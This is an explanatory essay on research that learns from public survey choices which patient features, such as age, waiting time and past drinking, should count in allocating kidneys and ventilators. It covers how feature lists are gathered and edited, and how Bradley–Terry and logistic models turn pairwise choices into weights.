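# Learning from public choices which patient features should count in allocating organs and other scarce care

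## What does it mean to learn morally relevant features from the public?

Organ allocation means deciding which patients receive donated organs when there are too few for everyone who needs one. Hospitals face the same problem with ventilators in an epidemic. These decisions depend on recipient features, which are facts about a patient that a rule could use, such as age, urgency, waiting time or past drinking. Since about 2016, a group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, many of them at Duke University, has tried to learn from the public which of these features should count and how much. They show people pairs of hypothetical patients, ask them to choose one from each pair, and fit a statistical model to the answers.

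Suppose two patients are both compatible with one available kidney. One is 35, has waited two years, and had five drinks a day before being diagnosed with kidney disease. The other is 65, has waited five years, and hardly drank. The older patient gets the kidney if waiting time decides, and the younger gets it if the decision rests on how many years of life a transplant is likely to add. A rule could combine the two by giving one point for each year waited and one point for each decade by which a patient is younger than the other. The younger patient would then have 2 + 3 = 5 points, the same as the older patient. They stay tied unless the younger patient loses points for past drinking, in which case the older patient gets the kidney.

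The numbers in such a rule are weights, which measure how strongly each feature counts for or against a patient. Every rule implies weights, even if some are zero. Tossing a coin gives zero weight to age, waiting time and drinking, and the points rule above gives zero weight to everything it leaves out, such as whether either patient has small children.

### How patients get kidneys now

Most of this research concerns kidneys in the United States. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2026), the federal agency that oversees transplantation, counted 95,492 people waiting for a kidney on 30 July 2026, about three and a half times the 27,574 kidney transplants performed in 2025. It also reports that 12 people die each day while waiting for an organ of any kind. Too few donors is only part of the problem. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*,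 found that 29.3% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors for transplant in 2024 were never transplanted. They also found that, three years after joining the list, 45.3% of adults who joined between 2019 and 2021 had received a kidney from a deceased or living donor, 28.2% were still waiting, 6.7% had died, and the rest had left the list for other reasons.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national list, sets the criteria. One of its committees drafts a policy, members of the public comment, and the board of directors votes, as HRSA's *Modernization in Action* describes. Federal regulation requires the board to base its policies on sound medical judgment and to seek the best use of donated organs (eCFR, *Allocation of organs*). A contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), operates the system day to day and has kept that role during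 a federal overhaul, according to *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026). HRSA can also intervene directly, as it did in November 2025, when the board changed the lung policy by emergency action in response to a HRSA directive (minutes, OPTN 2026).

A patient has to get onto the waiting list before any of these criteria apply. The hospital's transplant team first reviews the patient's medical history and orders blood tests, diagnostic tests and a mental health evaluation, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). HealthDay's *High hurdles thwart kidney patients pursuit of life saving transplants* (2026) reported a study in which fewer than a fifth of Americans referred for a kidney transplant completed the steps. Much of the selection therefore happens before patients are ranked, and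 better weights would not affect it.

When someone dies and leaves a usable kidney, a computer ranks the compatible candidates. HRSA's guide for patients describes two scores used in the ranking. One estimates how long the kidney will work compared with other kidneys. The other, the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, estimates how long the patient is likely to live with a transplant, based on four facts: age, time on dialysis, any previous transplant and a current diagnosis of diabetes. The fifth of kidneys expected to work longest go first to the fifth of patients expected to live longest. Children get priority for many of the longer-lasting kidneys. Patients whose immune systems would reject most organs get priority for the few they could accept. UNOS's *How we match organs* also lists distance from the donor's hospital and whether the patient was once a living donor. Lentine and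 colleagues note that, outside these special cases, priority depends mainly on how long a candidate's kidneys have been failing.

Under these rules the 35-year-old, if they have no diabetes and have never had a transplant, would probably come first for one of the longest-lasting kidneys, and the 65-year-old would come first for most of the others. Drinking before diagnosis appears in neither HRSA's account nor UNOS's list.

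Living donors supply kidneys too, often to a spouse or relative, but a willing donor may have the wrong blood type. Kidney exchange gets round this by letting patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, gives the example of a husband who cannot give to his wife and a sister who cannot give to her brother, where the sister can give to the wife and the husband to the brother. Large exchanges need an algorithm, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard one. Each patient–donor pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another when the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, is a possible swap. Exchanges usually cap cycles at two to four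 pairs because all the operations have to happen at once; otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. A chain begins with a donor who has no patient in the scheme and gives to a stranger, whose donor gives to the next patient, and so on. Every arrow has a weight, and the algorithm finds the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains with the largest total weight.

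Even an exchange designed only to maximize the number of transplants may have to choose between two patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two people get kidneys either way, so the exchange needs some other basis for choosing between the two type B patients. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights that real exchanges use to make such choices as often opaque, with a committee setting them ad hoc. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* partly supports this description. It gives the aims of the revision, which include helping hard-to-match pairs, but describes the changes to the points as invisible to the system's users.

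### What predicts, what people endorse, and what ought to count

Suppose a survey finds that people mostly choose the patient who drank less. Knowing each patient's drinking history then helps a model predict people's choices. To learn whether the same people think past drinking should count, researchers need to ask them. Neither finding establishes that past drinking ought to count, which would make it a morally relevant feature. Someone could accept both findings and still argue that a hospital should ignore past drinking because addiction is an illness, or because the drinking had nothing to do with the kidney failure.

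The features people say should count can differ from the features that predict their choices. In *AI Methods in Bioethics*, Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) consider people who say that race or religion should not count but whose choices depend on it anyway. They would change the model so that it ignores those features. That seems right for race, but it means trusting what people say over what they do, and researchers cannot settle from the data whether to do that. A respondent who says that drinking should not matter but picks the non-drinker every time may be acting on a prejudice she would disown, or she may have discovered, when faced with a case, that she does care about drinking.

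A feature can also predict choices without being anyone's reason for them. People may favour the 35-year-old only because a younger patient usually has more years to live. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest testing this by varying life expectancy separately from age. If people care about life expectancy rather than age, a rule that copies the weight they appear to give age will wrongly favour a 35-year-old with a short prognosis.

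Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that no survey can tell us which features ought to count, and that their own surveys show only what people believe. But elsewhere in the same article they describe their goal as a list of features that "are or are seen as morally relevant". This combines two different lists, one of features that are morally relevant and one of features that people believe are.

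### Starting from a theory, from cases, or from a list of features

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg distinguish top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of putting moral judgement into a computer, following Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*.

A top-down system starts from a principle. If programmers told it to maximise the years of life that transplants add, and gave it each patient's prognosis, it would send the kidney to the 35-year-old. Such a system is appealing because anyone can see why it chose that patient, but ethicists support many competing theories, and it is hard to justify building in one of them. A well-known compromise in medical ethics is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. But beneficence might favour the younger patient and justice the one who has waited longer, and the list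 does not settle which prevails. Rules without exceptions are easier to program, but most people reject some of their results. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that a computer could not trace the consequences of an act for everyone in the long run. This objection is weaker for kidneys than for morality in general, because the US system already estimates one important consequence, survival, from four facts about the patient.

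A bottom-up system starts from cases and assumes no theory. In the version that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch, perhaps a thousand people each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and say which option is wrong, then judge problems that others wrote. A deep learning model trains on 90% of the scenarios, and the researchers test its predictions on the rest. (They call this unsupervised learning because nobody gives the model its categories, although learning from labels such as the participants' verdicts is usually called supervised.) The advantage is that no researcher decides in advance what matters. But the model has to treat every word as possibly relevant, even the choice between "a" and "the", which takes a vast amount of data. It may also predict that people would pass over a 65-year-old patient without giving a reason that the patient could recognise as one. Freedman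 and colleagues also worry that such a model might rely on surface features that predict judgements in its training cases but not elsewhere.

Both papers favour the hybrid approach, in which people supply the list of features and a model estimates the weights. Researchers ask people which facts about a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They edit the replies into a list, create pairs of patients in which the listed features conflict, and fit a model to people's choices between them. With a handful of features instead of a whole vocabulary, the model needs far less data, and its weights show how much age or drinking counted. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would then adjust the model to predict what people would choose if they were informed, unconfused and unbiased.

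In the hybrid approach, whoever edits the list of features makes some of the moral decisions, because a feature left off the list has a weight of zero before anyone has made a choice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that editing can introduce bias and propose showing the edited list to new participants. They also doubt that features have fixed weights. Having five dependent children may count in a patient's favour, but count for less or nothing if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Freedman and colleagues add that people disagree with one another and with themselves, so any model can match only some of their judgements.

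### Why ask the public, and why not

One reason to ask the public is that it supplies the organs and much of the money. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that taxpayers who fund public hospitals have some right to see their values represented there, and that people may withdraw support from a hospital that ignores them. Organ donation is unusually dependent on goodwill. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reported that the number of kidneys available from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade, after thousands of people had taken their names off donor registries. They were alarmed partly by reports of teams removing organs from donors who still showed signs of life. The episode is evidence that donation depends on trust, but it is weak evidence about whether people would leave registries over how much weight a patient's age receives.

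Another reason is that the people who now make these decisions do so under poor conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. by a call about a donor and had minutes to choose among his patients, some of whom he presumably liked better than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but they often defer to certain members, fall into groupthink and meet too briefly to hear everyone. The surgeon's story applies less well to a national system in which a computer has already ranked the candidates. The criticism of committees applies better, because committees also draft the national criteria.

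Experts may also hold different values from the people they serve. Skorburg and colleagues think surveys could reveal such differences between patients and doctors or administrators. So far the evidence is indirect. Many respondents in the Duke surveys wanted transplant centres to consider a patient's dependents, violent crimes and misbehaviour that caused the disease. Most exchanges do not consider these features, so the surveys show a gap between public opinion and current policy, but they do not show what doctors think.

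The case for leaving the matter to clinicians and ethicists begins with the public's lack of relevant knowledge. Someone who spends a few minutes on a survey does not know how long a person with skin cancer in remission is likely to live, and Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should have expert advice on this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that the public can be misinformed, forgetful, confused, emotional or biased. Ethicists have also considered features that would not occur to most people in a short survey, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would add some of these to the list themselves. Patients do not always want experts to have less say. In February 2026, in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups objected that the unanimous advice of the OPTN's lung committee appeared not to have prevailed, and asked for an explanation.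 That committee included community representatives as well as clinicians.

A nephrologist can estimate how many years a transplant would give a 65-year-old, but medical knowledge can't determine how many of those years should count as much as three more years of waiting. The existing criteria already contain judgements of this sort. Priority for former living donors rewards a past gift, and applying the regulation's phrase "best use" of an organ requires someone to decide what makes a use good. The OPTN invites public comment on such choices, but respondents are self-selected, and HRSA describes the comment period as an opportunity for "the transplant community". A survey can reach people with no stake in a particular proposal.

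Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they do not want a real exchange to adopt the resulting weights. They would consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, though they admit that the right mix is unclear. They point out that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

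## Which features do people say should and should not count?

The hybrid approach requires a list of features before anyone chooses between patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the list in three steps: gathering, editing and testing. They ask which features should count and which should not, so that the model can leave out features whose influence people regard as a bias.

### Asking an open question

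Freedman and colleagues surveyed 100 people, paying each 85 cents. Participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new allocation policy. They then named four features that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. They spent nine minutes on average.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
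| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people can largely control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys, such as cancer | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, including life expectancy and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude, including mental preparation for surgery | 6 | 0 |

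These counts measure which features came to mind, so they can miss views that participants held but didn't mention. Freedman and colleagues note that 30 participants might have said yes if asked directly about criminal records, but few would think of crime when the subject is health policy. They also warn that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. They chose age because people often named it in informal trials and kidney policy already used it to some extent, so they hoped the distortion would be small.

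Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked similar questions about allocating scarce ventilators to COVID-19 patients. Their first survey, in June 2020, had 525 respondents chosen to match the UK population by age and gender. Each could name five features that it would be morally wrong to ignore and five that it would be wrong to consider, with a reason for each. Age came first again, with 81% saying it should count, followed by general health (73%), prospect of recovery (72%), dependents (36%) and severity of symptoms (31%). People most often wanted to exclude race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%), followed by religion and social status (24% each). Age was on this list too, at 19%. The instructions had again used age as an example, with a note that some people might want it included and others might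 not.

Ten respondents refused to name any feature that should count, and five of them said that picking any features was unfair or discriminatory. The form had five empty boxes, which made "none" an awkward answer. Chan and colleagues think more people might have refused if the survey had encouraged them to consider it.

Background information can also influence people's answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. They first told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four of the 20 then said that waiting time should matter only once a patient had waited about that long. Those four might have chosen a different threshold, or none, if the interviewer had not mentioned those numbers.

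### Sorting and editing the answers

Someone has to interpret each answer before it can be counted. Two researchers independently sorted the replies in Freedman and colleagues' survey, while Chan and colleagues used an outside coder. The coder put "age should matter" and "younger people should get priority" in one category and counted each participant once, however often they mentioned it. Counting each person once avoids inflating the totals, but the combined category doesn't show which age group people favored. The 81% who named age would include anyone who wanted older patients to come first.

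Sorting people's answers into categories can also replace their reasons with the researcher's. Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, held six focus groups with 31 people in Hannover, Germany, and sorted what they said under principles of justice taken from an earlier review. They put waiting time under medical urgency because the public in earlier studies had associated the two. But participants with no experience of transplantation valued waiting time because it seemed unfair that someone could wait for years while more urgent or better-matched patients kept overtaking them. A patient who had waited a long time but was still fairly well would have a strong claim if waiting time counts for reasons of fairness, but a weak one if it counts only as a sign of urgency.

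Freedman and colleagues then discarded features that the UNOS algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept any remaining category that more people wanted to include than to exclude. Criminal record passed this test because nine answers favoured including it and four favoured excluding it, although at least 87 of the 100 participants had not mentioned it. They next cut the list to the top three categories because mentions dropped sharply from 44 for the third category to 18 for the fourth, dependents. For the pairwise survey, they chose one example to represent each category. Alcohol stood for all health-related behaviour, so a participant who had written "diet" contributed to a question about drinking.

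Dropping compatibility makes sense if the purpose is to improve on an existing system, but it removes what some people consider most important. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* (Tong, Jan and colleagues, 2012), 37 Australians who were on dialysis or had received a transplant discussed and then ranked the criteria. They ranked matching between donor and recipient first, giving it an average of 14 points out of 15. The German groups also treated compatibility as a condition to meet before considering anything else.

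Editors also add features. Tong and colleagues, for example, added criteria from the literature to those their participants suggested. Editors can also split a vague feature into parts. In Chan and colleagues' first survey, about 5% of respondents said that criminal history should count and about 5% said that it should not. The researchers suspected that the two groups had different crimes in mind, so their second survey asked about violent and non-violent crime separately. In that survey, 46% said that a violent crime should count against a patient, and 21% said that a serious non-violent crime should.

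### Testing the edited list

In the second survey, run in November and December 2020, Chan and colleagues asked 505 other UK residents to rate 30 features drawn from the first. Respondents imagined a doctor choosing which of two patients would get the only ventilator. They rated how much each feature should count for or against a patient who had it, from +3 (strongly in favour) through 0 (should not count either way) to −3 (strongly against).

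| The patient… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| will die very soon without a ventilator | 2.02 |
| is pregnant | 1.98 |
| has waited a long time for a ventilator | 1.66 |
| is in extreme discomfort from severe symptoms | 1.62 |
| is a health worker who caught COVID-19 from patients | 1.44 |
| is expected to live a long time after treatment | 1.30 |
| has several dependents | 1.06 |
| is older | 0.47 |
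| has a lower chance of surviving even with treatment | −0.21 |
| is responsible for catching COVID-19 | −0.33 |
| caught COVID-19 through needless risky activities | −0.41 |
| committed a violent crime in the past | −0.65 |

Chan and colleagues ran two statistical tests on each feature. To test relevance, they recoded every neutral answer as 0 and every other answer as 1, then checked whether the average differed from 0.5. An average well above 0.5 means most people want the feature to count in one direction or the other, and an average well below 0.5 means most want it ignored. If the average is close to 0.5, the sample is split. To test direction, they checked whether the mean of the original ratings differed from 0. Because testing thirty features makes a false positive more likely, they divided the usual cutoff of 0.05 by 30 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was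 below 0.0017.

A significant result on the relevance test can therefore mean either that most respondents wanted a feature to count, as at least 86% did for being close to death, or that most did not, as with more than 75% for being a celebrity. At least 60% gave a neutral answer for each of eight features: being female, belonging to a minority race, being a celebrity, being a politician, past contributions to society, likely future contributions, non-violent crime and mental health problems. Respondents were split on whether six others should count at all: disability, obesity, physical fitness, UK citizenship, responsibility for the infection, and being a health worker who does not treat COVID-19 patients.

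People disagreed about whether a low chance of survival should count for or against a patient. It drew the largest share of negative ratings of any feature, 51%, but 28% thought it should count in the patient's favour. The mean rating was not significantly different from neutral, which obscures this disagreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that some people thought a ventilator would probably be wasted on such a patient, while others saw the patient as worse off.

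The second survey also showed how much the open question had missed. Only 3% of respondents mentioned pregnancy in the first survey, but 86% in the second wanted it to count in a patient's favour. For waiting time, the figures were 5% and 84%. If Chan and colleagues had kept only the most frequently mentioned features, as Freedman and colleagues did, they would have dropped two of the three that people rated highest.

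One weakness of ratings is that respondents can favour every patient without having to choose between them. Of the 30 features, 25 had a positive mean, including both being physically fit and being frail. A small positive mean is therefore poor evidence that people want a feature to help someone get a ventilator. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that some of the 43% who rated disability as neutral might still pass over a disabled patient if they had to choose between two.

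### Where people agree and where they divide

The Duke group has tested an edited list for kidneys too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg summarise the results of a survey by Doyle and colleagues, which they cite as work in progress, in phrases such as "almost all" instead of percentages. The features fall into three lists:

- **Widely accepted:** urgency, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life after the transplant. Most respondents also accepted smoking and drug and alcohol abuse, both before and after diagnosis.
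- **Widely rejected:** race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance.
- **Controversial:** mental health, violent or non-violent crime, and the number of children or elderly dependents.

Other studies support the list of rejected features. Almost everyone whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation before the interviewer raised them. The Australian patients agreed that race, gender and religion should not count. In Germany, the groups reached a consensus only on excluding sex and financial status.

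People disagree almost everywhere about whether having dependents should count. In the ventilator survey, 57% wanted dependents to count in a patient's favour and 41% were neutral. The German groups found family responsibility too hard to judge and preferred to leave it out, while the Australian patients disagreed about it. UK kidney patients ranked it among the least important factors but kept bringing it up in interviews, according to *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*. Supporters may also disagree about how dependents should count. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and others only about young children, so a model that adds the same amount for each dependent would misrepresent both.

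People also have different reasons for counting past behaviour. Keswani and colleagues found that some interviewees wanted to consider drinking because it might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done. The German groups were split in a similar way, and some participants objected that it is hard to say when someone is to blame for an illness. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) asked 172 UK adults about predicted behaviour, which removes the question of past guilt. For liver transplants, 76.5% would use a prediction that a patient will drink less, but only 24.7% would use a prediction that a patient will commit less crime. This suggests that behaviour matters to most people when it affects the organ. The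 cause of a bad outcome also seems to matter. In a randomised comparison, 69.8% accepted giving a patient lower priority because they were predicted not to take their medication, while 91.9% accepted it when the prediction did not involve behaviour.

In discussion, all six German groups suggested giving priority to people who had agreed, before falling ill, to donate their own organs, a feature missing from Freedman and colleagues' categories. Participants then saw that this would be unfair to children and people with dementia, who may be unable to consent. Some of the Australian patients objected to the same idea, saying that illness prevents certain people from registering as donors.

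But discussion did not produce a stable list. No German group agreed on how to allocate organs. When the facilitators asked them to compare hypothetical patients, some participants asked for more information or declined to decide, and some used criteria they had called irrelevant at the start. Tong and colleagues did obtain a ranking of 23 criteria by having each patient rank them privately after the discussion. Waiting time and urgency tied for second place, far ahead of dependents and lifestyle. However, any criterion a group had not mentioned scored zero for everyone in that group, so the ranking partly reflects what came up in conversation.

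### Does age count in itself?

Age came first in both open surveys, but some people may have named it only as a sign of something else, such as how many years a patient would gain or how likely the patient was to survive the operation. Others may favour a 35-year-old over a 65-year-old because the younger patient has had less life so far. This is the "fair innings" argument, which holds that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life and that those who have not yet had it should have priority. On this view, age still counts when both patients would gain the same number of years.

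According to *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, the public favours the young because it thinks they should have a chance to live and are likely to do better. The German groups mostly treated age as a sign of how much a patient would benefit, though some participants wanted children to come first because they had lived for less time.

The ventilator surveys suggest that people treat age mainly as a sign of medical prospects. Of the explanations people gave for naming age, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery, and only 7% were explicitly non-medical. In the second survey, a long life expectancy had a mean rating of 1.30 in the patient's favour, but only 21% of respondents thought that being older should count against someone. The mean rating for being older was slightly positive. This may be partly because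 respondents rated features generously in general, or because they felt that older patients are vulnerable, so it does not settle the matter.

The Australian patients ranked age fifth and life expectancy eleventh, partly because they doubted that anyone could predict how long a patient would live. They usually discussed age together with quality of life, dependents and time already spent waiting. Patients aged 50 or over gave age more importance than younger patients did, but the ranking did not record whether they wanted it to favor younger or older patients. Some older patients on dialysis accepted in principle that the young should come first but said they would not give up a kidney to a younger person who had waited less time.

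Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies life expectancy independently of age, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Keswani and colleagues did this in their pairwise choices. Freedman and colleagues gave patients' ages without saying how long they would live, and Keswani and colleagues gave the years to be gained but not the ages.

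In one version of the experiment, researchers would randomly divide respondents into three groups and ask all of them to choose between a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old. The first group would learn nothing about prognosis. The second would learn that each patient would gain ten years, and the third that the older patient would gain fifteen years and the younger one five. The description would state that the patients were the same in every other respect, including the risk of surgery, quality of life, waiting time and dependents. Respondents could also choose to toss a coin, an option the Duke group offers on its survey website, so that people who saw no important difference would not have to invent one.

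Suppose 80% of the first group choose the younger patient and nobody tosses a coin. If people use age only as a sign of how many years a patient would gain, the second group should split about evenly or toss the coin, and the third should mostly choose the older patient. If 80% of the second group still choose the younger patient, expected years cannot explain the preference. A result of 65% would suggest that expected years accounted for about half of the younger patient's lead over an even split.

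The experiment would leave some doubts. A 35-year-old who stands to gain only ten years probably has another serious illness, and respondents might react to that illness or not believe the figure. Life expectancy could also be a sign of something else, such as the quality of those years. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that no feasible set of experiments could answer every question of this kind.

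If people care about age only as a sign of how long a patient will live, a rule that follows their views should use predicted years of life. Age would still affect the prediction, as it does in the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, but medical data would determine how much. If people care about age in itself, the rule needs a separate weight for it, and the 65-year-old could lose the kidney to a younger patient with the same prognosis.

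## How do choices between two patients become numerical weights?

Once researchers have edited the list of features, they still need to decide how much each one should count in a rule. They could ask people for the numbers, and Keswani and colleagues came close to doing this in their interviews. After the 20 participants had chosen one patient from each of three pairs, the interviewer showed them five ways of making such decisions, including following their gut, applying if–then rules, and giving every feature a weight and comparing the totals. Many said the weighting method was closest to their own. But when the interviewer asked about the weights, they could say only which features counted more than others. One participant gave the transplant's chance of success more weight than obesity, waiting time or dependents, but didn't give a number for any of them.

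Researchers infer the weights from choices in which features conflict. Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life from a kidney than patient B, but B has waited longer. If a respondent picks A when B has waited four years longer, but picks B when the gap is six years, she values ten years of life at somewhere between four and six years of waiting. If A had both waited longer and stood to gain more, choosing A would have shown only that she counts at least one of the two features in a patient's favour.

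Real respondents do not switch this cleanly, so researchers use models that predict the chance of each answer and look for the weights that make the answers they received most probable.

### Scores for whole patients

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ignores features altogether. It treats each comparison as a contest, gives every patient a positive score, and sets the chance of choosing patient i over patient j at:

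P(i over j) = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

People are expected to choose a patient with a score of 3 over a patient with a score of 1 three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of the scores.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for each pair. Respondents choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the researchers can fix one score at any value. They set a's score to 1, and the model then gives b a score of 0.57 and c 0.40.

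| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63% | 1 ÷ 1.57 = 64% |
| a over c | 72% | 1 ÷ 1.40 = 71% |
| b over c | 58% | 0.57 ÷ 0.97 = 59% |

The predictions are slightly off because the model has to match three percentages with only two adjustable scores. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. The odds of a over b are 63 to 37, or 1.70, and the odds of b over c are 58 to 42, or 1.38. The odds of a over c should be 1.70 × 1.38 = 2.35, which is a 70% chance, but respondents chose a 72% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Lowering a's score would improve the prediction for a over b and worsen the one for a over c. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, spreads the error so that each patient's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. Patient a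 won 135 of 200 comparisons, and the scores predict about 135.

An error of one percentage point does no harm here. But the model would fail badly if most people chose patient a over b, b over c, and c over a, because no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that psychologists have documented inconsistencies of this kind for decades, especially when people compare options side by side.

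### Scores built from features

Scores for a, b and c are no help with a fourth patient who was not in the survey. To rank new patients, researchers have to build the score out of features. They multiply each of the patient's features by its weight and add up the results:

V = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The total V can be negative, while a Bradley–Terry score has to be positive, so they set the score at e^V, where e is the constant 2.718. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and dividing the top and bottom by A's score gives:

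P(A over B) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the difference V(A) − V(B) is 0, the function gives 50%; a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. This difference is the sum of the weighted differences between the two patients' features, so a logistic regression on those feature differences is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are exponentials of weighted sums.

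In the earlier example, the 35-year-old has waited two years and the 65-year-old has waited five. Suppose the younger patient would gain ten more years of life than the older one, and a survey has produced weights of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.2 for each year waited. The younger patient leads by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 on years of life and trails by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on waiting. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that 60% of respondents would choose the younger patient. If the younger patient drank heavily before diagnosis, and heavy drinking has a weight of −0.8, the difference becomes −0.4 and the predicted share falls to 40%.

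Dividing one weight by another gives the trade-off between two features. Here, 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, so each year of life gained counts as much as half a year of waiting. Heavy drinking cancels out 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 years of waiting. Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution. Howard, Jan and colleagues (2011), in *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs*, planned to calculate these ratios from a discrete choice experiment with about 1,000 Australians. In this kind of survey, the options differ in several features at once, and researchers infer the weights from people's choices. Ratios are also easier to discuss than raw weights because they are in familiar units. A transplant committee could debate whether a year of life gained should count as much as six months of waiting.

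### A survey with eight patients

Freedman and colleagues applied the method to the three features left on their list. They gave each feature two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. They described the drinking as before diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies patients from the waiting list. These values combine into eight possible patients, which make 28 pairs.

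The researchers recruited 289 people online, paid them a dollar each, and asked them to imagine that they had one kidney to give. Each person judged all 28 pairs in random order, which took seven minutes on average and produced 8,092 choices in total. Half of the participants saw the two patients in each pair with their positions swapped, in case people tended to favour whoever was at the top of the screen.

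| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score, estimated separately | Score, built from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
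| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects what seems to be a misprint. The journal article gives the same eight numbers in a different order, with 0.132 for the young patient with cancer and 0.291 for the young heavy drinker. That order cannot be right if the scores come from features. When weights add inside an exponential, their effects on the score multiply, so the young heavy drinker with cancer should score 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038, but the article gives 0.089. It lists the patients by popularity but appears to list these scores by the patients' identification numbers. Once each score is next to the right patient, all the products agree. An earlier version of the article by Freedman and colleagues contains the same error. A reader who relied on the printed column would conclude that respondents minded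 cancer more than heavy drinking, but their choices show the opposite.

Each multiplier comes from comparing the top patient with one who differs in a single feature. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies the score by 0.089, heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.132, and cancer in remission multiplies it by 0.291. The natural logarithms of these multipliers, −2.42, −2.03 and −1.23, are the weights. When two patients differ in only one of these features, the model predicts that 92% of choices will go to the younger patient, 88% to the lighter drinker, and 77% to the patient who has not had cancer.

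These scores also predict choices when features conflict. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (0.132) should be chosen over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank (0.089) about 60% of the time. If the 30-year-old has also had cancer, the score drops to 0.038, and the older patient should be chosen about 70% of the time. For these respondents, age outweighed heavy drinking or cancer alone, but not both together.

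The separately estimated scores don't assume that a feature has the same effect on every patient, so they provide a check on the feature-based model. Heavy drinking multiplies the score by 0.10 for a healthy 30-year-old, 0.15 for a 30-year-old with cancer, 0.16 for a healthy 70-year-old and 0.12 for a 70-year-old with cancer. The geometric mean is 0.13, almost the same as the single multiplier in the feature-based model. That multiplier is a fair summary here, though it understates the penalty for the healthy 30-year-old.

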